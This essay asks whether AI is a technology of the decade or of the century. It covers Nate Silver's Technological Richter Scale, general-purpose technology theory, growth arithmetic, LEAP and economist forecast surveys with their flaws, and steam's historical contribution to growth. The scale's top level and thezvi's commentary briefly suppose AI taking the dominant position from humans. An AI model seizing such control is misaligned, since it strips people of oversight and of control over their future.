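# Is AI a technology of the decade or of the century, and how urgent does that make its governance?

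## What makes a technology one of the decade or one of the century?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do work that normally requires human thought. The systems behind the current interest in AI learn from very large quantities of text, images and code, and they can write, program, translate and hold a conversation. How much they will change the economy and society is an open question, and predictions differ unusually widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts, has run a regular panel on the subject since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which describes that panel, contrasts the heads of AI companies, who talk of curing all diseases and replacing whole classes of jobs, with sceptics who expect at most a modest boost to productivity.

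To prepare for AI, a government has to decide what kind of technology it is. Social media changed how people spend their evenings and get their news, but existing ministries and courts could mostly handle the rules it required on privacy, content and children. Electricity required grids, safety codes, new regulators and eventually rebuilt factories. If AI resembles social media, a government can perhaps wait for problems and legislate for them one at a time, but if it resembles electricity, decades of construction and retraining lie ahead. AI may also resemble neither, in which case experience with both is a poor guide.

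### Silver's scale

Nate Silver, an American statistician best known for his election forecasts, describes a Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024). It ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by their impact on society. The blogger thezvi reproduces the passage that defines it in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The bottom half of the scale, below the levels that matter for AI, is for small things: a 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, a 3 is a patent or a prototype, and a 5 is a product that matters within its own category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper.

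| Level | Description | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year: disrupts its field, with some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | Technology of the decade: measurably changes everyday life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | Technology of the century: disrupts the whole of society | Electricity, automobiles, the internet |
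| 9 | Technology of the millennium: changes the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A new epoch: alters the fate of the planet | Humans becoming the dominant species; AI taking that position from them |

Silver took two features from the scale that the physicist Charles Richter devised for earthquakes in 1935. One is logarithmic spacing, which means that each level stands for ten times the impact of the level below. A technology of the century is therefore ten times as consequential as a technology of the decade, and a technology of the millennium a hundred times. The levels are also wide. Two inventions at 8.0 and 8.9 would share a level and differ about eightfold, so "as big as electricity" and "as big as the internet" may be quite different forecasts. (When thezvi put the two to a poll of his readers, electricity won easily.)

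One step on Richter's scale is a tenfold increase in measured shaking, but Silver doesn't say what increases tenfold on his scale, and there is no obvious unit for it.

Silver also borrows the pattern of rarity from earthquakes. Small earthquakes are common and large ones rare, and he supposes that inventions are similar, with each level about ten times rarer than the one below. The names of the levels follow this rule, with one technology of the decade every ten years, one of the century every hundred and one of the millennium every thousand. If the names are taken literally, a thousand years would bring a hundred inventions at level 7, ten at level 8 and one at level 9. An invention known only to have reached at least level 7 would then have roughly a 9% chance of being at level 8 and a less than 1% chance of being at level 9.

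This rule is a useful but weak starting point. Silver's three examples at level 8 all came into wide use within the past century and a half, which is more than the rule allows. AI might also break the pattern. thezvi finds it hard to imagine an AI that reaches level 9 and stops there, since a system that powerful could probably help build a more capable one. Anyone who gives level 9 a substantial probability is relying on something particular to AI rather than on how often great inventions have appeared. That includes the average expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), who gives level 9 a 24% chance by 2040.

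Silver puts the blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. thezvi thinks this is absurd and would give the blockchain a low 6 at best. He cites reader polls and a chatbot's estimate that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, compared with a total market value of about $2 trillion for all cryptocurrencies. He also thinks Silver underrates credit cards, which might deserve an 8 if debit cards are counted with them.

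None of this evidence is strong. The polls record the opinions of one blogger's followers, and the dollar comparison compares time saved over decades with the price of an asset on a given day. But Silver offers no better method. Murphy and colleagues, who put the scale to their panel, accept that they have none either. They say they will never score the answers because the question is "inherently subjective".

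Silver ranks nuclear weapons at 9, though he concedes that their effect on daily life is not obvious, at least to people who live under a superpower's protection. He ranks them so high because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, and he is thinking in terms of expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They are the only entry in the table ranked largely for what they might do rather than for what they did. So two people could both call AI a 9 and mean nearly opposite things, if one expects it to transform ordinary life and the other expects ordinary life to go on much as before under a new threat. The panel's survey differs from Silver's scale because it asks about AI's "net impact", which respondents may read as the good minus the bad, whereas Silver counts a catastrophe towards the score.

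### General-purpose technologies

Economists have an older and more exact term. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The definition goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. It has three criteria:

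- **Pervasiveness.** The technology spreads to most sectors.
- **Improvement.** It gets better over time, so that its users' costs keep falling.
- **Innovation spawning.** It makes it easier to invent and produce new goods and processes.

Most of the interest in the idea comes from the third criterion. A factory gains something by replacing its steam engine with an electric motor, but it gains much more if its owner redesigns the building around the motor. Somebody has to think of that redesign, pay for it and train people to work in the new building. The gains from a general-purpose technology therefore depend on a long series of other people's inventions, which is one reason electricity took decades to show its full effect.

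The criteria for a general-purpose technology identify what kind of technology something is, but they don't measure how large its effects are, so AI could share that classification with electricity and still not be a technology of the century. A technology used in "most sectors" may be one that every firm depends on or one that every firm uses a little, and it may improve quickly or slowly. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the discipline of chemical engineering as a historical example alongside steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, though few people would rate its effects as highly as electricity's.

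Economists have already had this argument about information technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in a chapter comparing the electrical era with the computer era, conclude that the two are similar, and they expected faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. They report that the economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology did not measure up to electricity and would not have such good results. The two sides disagreed about how large the effects would be, though both could accept that computers were pervasive, improving and a source of further inventions.

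A technology can score highly without meeting the criteria. Nuclear weapons do, even though only one sector uses them and a handful of governments own them all.

### What "how big is AI?" runs together

Much of the disagreement about how big a technology AI is comes from people answering different questions. Murphy and colleagues sort their forecasting questions into categories, including capabilities, adoption and impacts, and these categories are worth extending.

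*Capability* is what a system can do when tested. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it by how long the software tasks a model can complete would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into use. One measure for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it. Murphy and colleagues take this share to be 4.1% for the United States in November 2024, the midpoint of estimates from 1.6% to 6.6%. Nobody could have calculated it from tests of what the models could do.

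*Total impact* is all the change a technology eventually brings, however long it takes. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has called AI "more profound than electricity or fire". That is a claim about total impact, and it has no deadline, so slow progress in any one year does not count against it.

*Speed* is how soon the impact arrives. The Second Thoughts blog post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* shows that someone can expect AI to have a huge impact without expecting it soon. The blogger considers predictions of massive change within a few years unrealistic, and some readers take him for a sceptic, but he also sees a strong case that people will build level 10 AI within 50 years. He would presumably give a moderate answer for AI's level in 2030 and the highest possible answer for 2075. The panel's survey fixes the date at 2040, so a low score may come from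 someone who expects AI's impact to be minor or from someone who expects it to be enormous but late.

thezvi's post, written when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, also relies on the distinction between capability and impact. He conceded that AI had not yet mattered as much as the inventions at level 7, but held that it was already certain to reach level 8 even if the models improved no further, because people would go on cutting costs and fitting the existing models into their lives and work. On this view, impact can keep growing for years after capability stops improving. Testing the models would not refute this view, though it may still be wrong. More than half of those who answered his poll doubted that even the next generation of models would match the internet.

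*Harm* need not rise or fall with any of the other four. The microwave reached nearly every kitchen and hurt almost nobody. But a technology can also threaten everyone when very few people have it, so slow diffusion of AI through offices and hospitals would offer little protection if a small group could do great damage with a capable system. The panel also treats harm separately, asking about AI's overall impact in one round in the spring of 2026 and about risks in the next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the round on risks.

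At the very top of the scale, this independence no longer holds. Silver's example of a level 10 event is AI taking the dominant position from humans. Thezvi, who thinks the odds of surviving such an event are poor, argues that most people who are calm about AI are calm because they do not expect a 10. He is himself optimistic about level 8, except that AI might make possible some highly disruptive technology against which no defence exists. That possibility is reason enough to assess harm separately from a technology's place on the scale. Even a government convinced that AI was merely a technology of the century would have to consider how it could be misused.

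The speed of a change affects how urgent its governance is at least as much as its size does. An enormous change over fifty years leaves time to try a policy, see it fail and replace it, while a smaller change that arrives in three years may not.

### The arithmetic of growth

Silver's levels have no unit, but economists' forecasts do. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything that an economy produces for sale or public use in a year, and its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises, after inflation, from one year to the next. GDP can grow because people work more hours, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because they get more out of the same hours and machines. Economists call the last of these a rise in total factor productivity: output per combined unit of labour and capital. They usually calculate it as what is left over when they have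 accounted for the rest. With the conventional weights of one third for capital and two thirds for labour,

growth of GDP = growth of total factor productivity + ⅓ × growth of capital + ⅔ × growth of labour.

Suppose GDP grows by 2%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 0.5%. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point and labour for about 0.33, which leaves about 0.67 for total factor productivity.

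Some forecasts of AI's effect are for GDP and others are for productivity, and the two can differ a good deal. Building a data centre raises GDP that year, even if it never makes anyone more productive. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025, but this reflects spending, not productivity. A lasting rise in productivity also makes new investment worthwhile, so GDP eventually rises by more than productivity did, about one and a half times as much in the standard model with the weights above.

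Neither figure measures everything Silver's scale is meant to cover. GDP doesn't count the time a microwave saves at home or the risk of nuclear war.

Small differences in growth rates are easier to judge with an example. In this one, an economy with an output of 100 would grow by 2% a year without AI, and AI adds 0.07, 0.7 or 7 percentage points to that rate for ten years.

| Added by AI each year | Growth rate | Output after ten years | Gain over no AI |
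|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 121.9 | – |
| 0.07 points | 2.07% | 122.7 | 0.7% |
| 0.7 points | 2.7% | 130.5 | 7.1% |
| 7 points | 9% | 236.7 | 94% |

Adding 0.07, 0.7 or 7 percentage points to annual growth would make a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, roughly $250 billion, $2.6 trillion or $34 trillion larger in the tenth year. The smallest gain would be practically undetectable, since statistical agencies often revise their estimates of a year's growth by more than 0.07 points. An extra 0.7 points would show up after some years, and economists would argue about its cause. An extra 7 points would be obvious without statistics, because the economy would double in about eight years instead of thirty-five.

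How long the extra growth lasts matters as much as its rate. In the middle case, output after ten years is about 7% higher than it would have been. If AI has by then done what it can and growth returns to 2%, the economy stays 7% larger permanently. If AI instead keeps prompting new inventions and growth stays at 2.7%, the gap widens every year, and after fifty years output is 41% higher. The two paths are identical for the first ten years, so a forecaster can't use growth figures from that decade to choose between them and needs to explain why growth rose.

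## What do experts say when asked for probabilities?

The claim that AI will be as big as electricity doesn't include a date or a probability. Two research projects have tried to be more precise by asking large groups of people for numbers. One is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, whose members have placed AI on Silver's scale. The other is a survey in which economists and AI experts forecast how fast the American economy would grow if AI improved slowly, moderately or rapidly. The two projects share several authors and much of their method, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

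### The panel and its answers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. In its first three surveys, 339 experts took part at least once, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts, and most of those on the panel finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Murphy and colleagues divide the experts into 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Just over half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the company employees work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

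For most questions, the institute gives panelists some background, past data where there are any, and an exact rule for how the answer will be determined. Someone forecasting a quantity gives three figures: a middle estimate, a low figure that they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The institute pays for accuracy on questions that will be settled soon, using a scoring formula under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90.

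The question about Silver's scale is not among those it scores. In the summer of 2025 the experts gave, on average, a 32% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium by 2040, while the public gave 22%. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, with these average answers:

| AI's level in 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or below (technology of the decade, or less) | 30% | 34.5% |
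| 8 (technology of the century) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (technology of the millennium) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (a new epoch) | 11% | 8.5% |

The probability experts gave to level 9 or above therefore rose from 32% to 35%. Some of this change may come from different people answering, so the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times provide better evidence. Among them, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Because each level is ten times the one below, the experts' forecast rose by a factor of about 1.6 and the superforecasters' by about 2.5.

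The superforecasters' most common answer also changed. In 2025 it was "technology of the decade", to which 38% of them gave their highest probability. By the spring of 2026 it was "technology of the century", with 43%. Experts had already favoured "technology of the century" in 2025, and the share who gave it their highest probability grew from 38% to 53%.

It is less clear how much this shift means. The institute reports that 74% of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. So about a quarter of them changed their forecasts by more than tenfold in nine months. Some of these people must have learned something, but it is hard to believe that most had a firm view to begin with.

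### What an average of 8 hides

The experts' average of 8.06 is close to level 8, which would make AI comparable to electricity, but on average they give that outcome only a 35% chance. They consider a larger impact equally likely and a smaller one nearly as likely. If every expert were certain of level 8, the average would be almost the same, and a government could reasonably plan for that outcome. Given the experts' actual forecasts, a government that did so would be preparing for something they think will probably not happen.

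Averaging the levels also treats the step from 7 to 8 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which on Silver's definition is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Call the impact of a level 8 technology 1. Levels 7, 9 and 10 then have impacts of 0.1, 10 and 100, and the experts' expected impact is

0.30 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 13.8.

That expected impact is about fourteen times the impact of electricity, and four-fifths of it comes from the 11% chance of level 10. The figure itself means little because the scale has no unit. But the difference between the expected impact and the most likely outcome, which is a technology of the century, matters for policy. The expected impact depends almost wholly on whether the 11% is a considered judgement or a number people gave because the list included a level 10.

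The levels also don't measure whether the change will be welcome. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about that, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. In the institute's next survey, on risks, experts and superforecasters also thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. These answers are compatible, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still expect a disaster along the way, as people might reasonably have done with aviation.

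### Forecasts of growth

Forecasts of economic growth can eventually be checked against official statistics, unlike answers about Silver's scale. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected growth forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and half in policy research. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

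Each respondent gave an unconditional forecast, which is what they expected all things considered, and conditional forecasts of what would follow if a given scenario came about. The three scenarios describe what AI might be able to do by 2030, but don't specify how widely people would use it. AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The last two columns below show the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecast of annual GDP growth over 2025–2029 if it comes about.

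| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Probability | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student; handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload the dishwasher in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells; handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
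| Rapid | Outperform people at most mental and physical tasks; cut years of research to months or days; help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting the three growth figures by their probabilities gives 2.47%, very close to the economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5%, although medians need not combine this way. The overall forecast is ordinary because the economists think the rapid scenario is unlikely and would add only about a percentage point to growth if it happened. If they had instead expected growth of 30% a year in that scenario, a figure economists often use to mark "explosive" growth, the same 14% probability would have raised the weighted average above 6%.

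The other groups gave similar answers for 2030 but differed more for 2050. The next table gives median forecasts of annual growth over the five years before each date.

| Group | Unconditional, 2030 | Unconditional, 2050 | Rapid scenario, 2030 | Rapid scenario, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
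| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The first column shows little of the divide people often describe between cautious economists and excited technologists over AI and growth. Even 2.5% is mildly optimistic, since government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The AI experts differ greatly from the economists only in the last column, and even there the median AI expert's forecast is far below 30%.

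The economists' rapid scenario is a large change by normal standards. If growth reached 3.5%, the economy in 2050 would be 25% bigger than in their unconditional forecast. They expect the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%. The United States has had these levels of growth, labor force participation and wealth concentration before, but never all at the same time.

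The economists expected AI to add little to growth even in the rapid scenario, where it outperforms people at most tasks by 2030. The reason they gave most often was slow diffusion: firms took decades to get the full benefit of electricity and computers. This can't be the whole explanation, because firms would have had twenty years to use the technology by 2050. If delay were the main obstacle, the forecasts should climb steeply between 2030 and 2050. The AI experts' forecast rises from 3.7% to 5.3%, but the economists' rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. The economists must expect something else to hold growth down for a long time, and they also cited an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

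Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have leaned too heavily on the charts of past growth the survey showed them. By contrast, the most optimistic fifth of respondents expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every drag on growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful statistic in such a world.

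The median forecasts are very uncertain. For the rapid scenario in 2050, the economists' median range is 1% to 7% growth, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it. At 1%, the economy would be growing more slowly than it does today, even with AI that can do nearly everything.

A forecast of 2.5% growth is consistent with a forecast of level 8, because a technology of the century may leave growth close to its trend. The growth forecast fits less well with LEAP's 35% chance of level 9 or above. Either a few decades of growth figures don't capture most of what makes a technology as important as agriculture or the printing press, or people give bolder answers when the question has no units.

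### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Suppose one economist forecasts growth of 2% and another forecasts 5%. The first may doubt that very capable AI will arrive, or she may expect it to arrive but have little effect on growth. Tests of new AI models could settle a disagreement about whether it will arrive, but no test result would settle one about its effect on growth.

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham (2025) on why forecasters differ: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." This is at least partly right. Daron Acemoglu is among the most sceptical economists, while Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek have reviewed models in which growth accelerates without limit. The three largely agree on the economic theory but apply it to very different kinds of AI.

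Karger and colleagues tested the claim on their own data by splitting up the variance of the forecasts. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The calculation for growth went as follows.

They began with each economist's low, middle and high forecasts and fitted a bell curve to them, once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They had not collected low and high forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they treated those two as a single scenario and worked backwards: they looked for the curve that, when mixed with the rapid one at that economist's own probability, would reproduce the unconditional forecast. For between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, no such curve existed, and Karger and colleagues left those answers out. They then pooled the rest and divided the spread in two:

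total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages.

Finally, they split each half into the uncertainty individual economists have about their own forecasts and the differences between economists, which gives four parts.

| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
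| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4% of the total for 2030, and all but 0.3 points of that concerns how AI of a given ability would affect growth. The same pattern holds for wealth inequality and is stronger for labour force participation, where disagreement about effects makes up 39.7% of the variance in the 2050 forecasts and disagreement about the scenarios makes up 0.2%.

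This seems to refute Cunningham, but the size of the gap owes a lot to one belief that the economists share. With two scenarios, rapid and not rapid, the bottom two rows of the table together equal

*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*²,

where *p* is the average probability of the rapid scenario and *d* is the difference in expected growth between the two. Karger and colleagues put the standard deviation of the 2030 forecasts at 1.49 points, which makes the total variance about 2.23. The bottom two rows are 5.1% of that, or 0.114 (the table's parts add up to slightly more because of rounding). With *p* at 0.14, *d* comes out at just under one percentage point.

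Even if the economists were as divided about AI as possible, with half certain of rapid progress and half certain it won't happen, their disagreement about the scenarios would contribute only 0.25 × *d*², or about 0.24. Their disagreement about effects already contributes 0.36, so it was almost bound to be the larger of the two. Whether people expect rapid progress can't matter much to their growth forecasts if they think it would add only one point to growth.

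For someone who thinks the rapid scenario would add 25 points, *d*² is more than 600 times as large. The economists' actual, mild disagreements about that scenario would then produce about twice as much variance as everything in the table combined. Cunningham may therefore be right about the public argument, which includes people who expect explosive growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed. They acknowledge that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations of AI.

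Karger and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Each scenario combines many abilities, from writing novels to loading dishwashers, so two people who both pictured the rapid scenario may have pictured different machines. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. Based on the written answers, they judge this effect to be small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

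Two further comparisons support them. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest. LEAP's panelists, who answered similar questions in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but made much the same economic forecasts.

### When experts expect human-level AI

Many surveys ask when AI will reach a milestone, rather than what effect it will have. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a strict definition. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as a human professional, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that fell short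 of this standard in even one of those occupations would not count as AGI.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's middle estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters' middle estimate was 2047. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, well below the 35% chance the same experts gave to level 9 or above by 2040. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from medians and the other from averages, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to rival the printing press before it meets this definition, and that expecting AGI late doesn't mean expecting AI's effects to be small.

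In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at all tasks, and their median answer was 2047 (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). That is close to LEAP's dates, but the agreement is only slightly reassuring because the answer depends heavily on the question. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that the median moved by 69 years when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. One of LEAP's authors replied that a job is more than a bundle of tasks, which may explain some of the difference but hardly all 69 years. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), cautions that its respondents' expertise is in AI research. That expertise doesn't qualify them to predict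 when institutions such as hospitals will rely on AI.

### How far to trust the numbers

Few of the people invited to these surveys take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and received 147 completed surveys, about 3%, of which they kept 121. They had hoped to include a good number of famous economists, but only two took part. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited.

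LEAP did somewhat better, with about 7% of the experts on its lists taking part, but they too differed from those who didn't. Of those who answered its first survey, 28% had some tie to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, and concern about AI is common in it. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered.

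Both teams gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and found that this changed the results little. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can only correct for recorded traits. An economist who spends eight hours on a survey about AI probably thinks the subject is more important than a colleague of the same age and nationality who deletes the invitation.

The two surveys also disagree on a simple question about how much AI will be used at work by 2030. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours, while Karger and colleagues' median economist expected 10.1%. The starting point doesn't explain the gap, because LEAP's respondents had seen a lower figure for current use (2% against about 3%). Nor does profession seem to explain it, since LEAP's economists don't differ systematically from its other experts.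 A gap of nearly two to one for 2030 is reason to doubt the precision of answers for 2040 and 2050.

Bouchard mainly objects to the wording of LEAP's scenarios. The panel chose among slow, moderate and rapid progress, much as Karger and colleagues' respondents did. Even the slow scenario had AI handling half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and composing songs as good as a record label's, and the panel had no option for "hardly any progress". People who see such progress described as slow may come to think of it as the least that could happen and adjust their other answers upwards.

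One of LEAP's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought it had already happened. Two groups of informed people could read the same paragraph, one as wildly optimistic and the other as out of date, which is itself a problem. METR found in May 2026 that a model could complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, which suggests that at least the programming part of the scenario was not far-fetched by then. The finding doesn't show the same for the household robots.

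The same exchange revealed a more technical fault in LEAP's original report, which gave the average expert's chance of the rapid scenario as 23%. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Bouchard compares this to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a volcano has erupted. A sensible person would answer 0% or 100%, and would give the same answer whether they thought an eruption 51% or 99% likely. The answer is a predicted share of votes, and the probability can't be recovered from it.

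The blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). Even asking for the chance that the panel as a whole would choose "rapid" would give a different number from asking for the chance of rapid progress itself. If someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time when it happens and to announce it mistakenly 20% of the time when it doesn't, their chance of a "rapid" verdict is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. titotal doubts that many panelists did such sums in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody can now tell which question each panelist was answering.

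The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, but copies of the report with the old wording are still online. Ezra Karger, an author of both surveys, told titotal that the mistake had no large effect on the results because each main finding rests on several questions. That is fair, but the 23% was the panel's most direct answer about the speed of AI progress, and it can no longer be used as a probability.

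Karger and colleagues' question about the scenarios has something like the milder version of this problem. They asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, so the economists' 14% is strictly the probability of a verdict by that panel. By titotal's reasoning, it may be somewhat higher than the probability the economists would give to the AI outcome itself.

The question about Silver's scale probably doesn't have the same fault. The institute says it asked panelists how likely each level is. It also has no need to make them predict a later vote, which is done to allow scoring, because it will never score this question. The description alone isn't conclusive, since the institute at first described the scenario question in terms of probabilities too, and titotal noticed two other questions about what percentage of the panel would say something. If the scale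 question were also of that kind, the 35% and the 11% would be predicted shares of a later vote. The rise between 2025 and 2026 would still mean something, because the same people would have answered the same question twice.

The 11% for level 10 also deserves more suspicion than the other figures because people may well give some probability to any option on a list. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of events such as being struck by lightning as a guide. The LEAP author who replied regards this as a special difficulty with very small probabilities, and 11% is not very small. Still, level 10 supplies four-fifths of the expected impact calculated above, so an error in the 11% would have a large effect on the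 total.

Summaries can distort even accurate forecasts. Good Judgment, the company that supplies the panel's superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that an institute blog post made them sound more confident than the full report did that AI would soon match them at forecasting. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

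Forecasts that can already be checked have usually underestimated AI. When the institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the best result on METR's tests was tasks of about an hour and a half, completed with 80% reliability. The median expert expected the figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published the Mythos result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the best published result had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount the median expert expected by December. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, but getting there from 3 hours and 6 minutes takes fewer than one and a half doublings.

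One benchmark could be a fluke, but the Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

That is a good reason to think the rapid scenario more likely than the economists' 14%, but a much weaker reason to expect faster growth. If the economists are right that the rapid scenario adds about one percentage point to growth, doubling its probability to 28% raises their growth forecast by less than 0.15 points. Their one-point estimate is the more doubtful judgement, and no benchmark can test it. The closest thing to a test is how earlier general-purpose technologies affected growth.

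## How did steam, electricity and computers change growth, and how fast?

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed cited electricity and computers to explain why even very capable AI would add little to growth. Economic historians estimate that steam, electricity and computers contributed less to productivity than their reputations suggest, and that the largest contributions came decades after the technologies were invented.

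The estimates come from growth accounting, which splits growth between labour, capital and total factor productivity. Historians apply it here to a single technology, which can raise output per worker in two ways. Each worker may have more of the new machines (capital deepening), or the machines may become cheaper to build and run (a gain in total factor productivity). The sum of the two effects is the technology's contribution to growth, in percentage points a year.

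### Steam

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) makes this calculation for Britain. Between 1870 and 1910, steam engines earned about 2.2% of national income and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, so capital deepening contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year, to growth. The annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so the saving came to about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is another 0.05 points a year. Stationary engines therefore contributed 0.14 points a year, and a separate calculation for railways adds 0.07.

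Steam added only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to growth between 1760 and 1830, roughly the period of the industrial revolution. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, and about two-thirds of that came from railways rather than engines in mills and mines.

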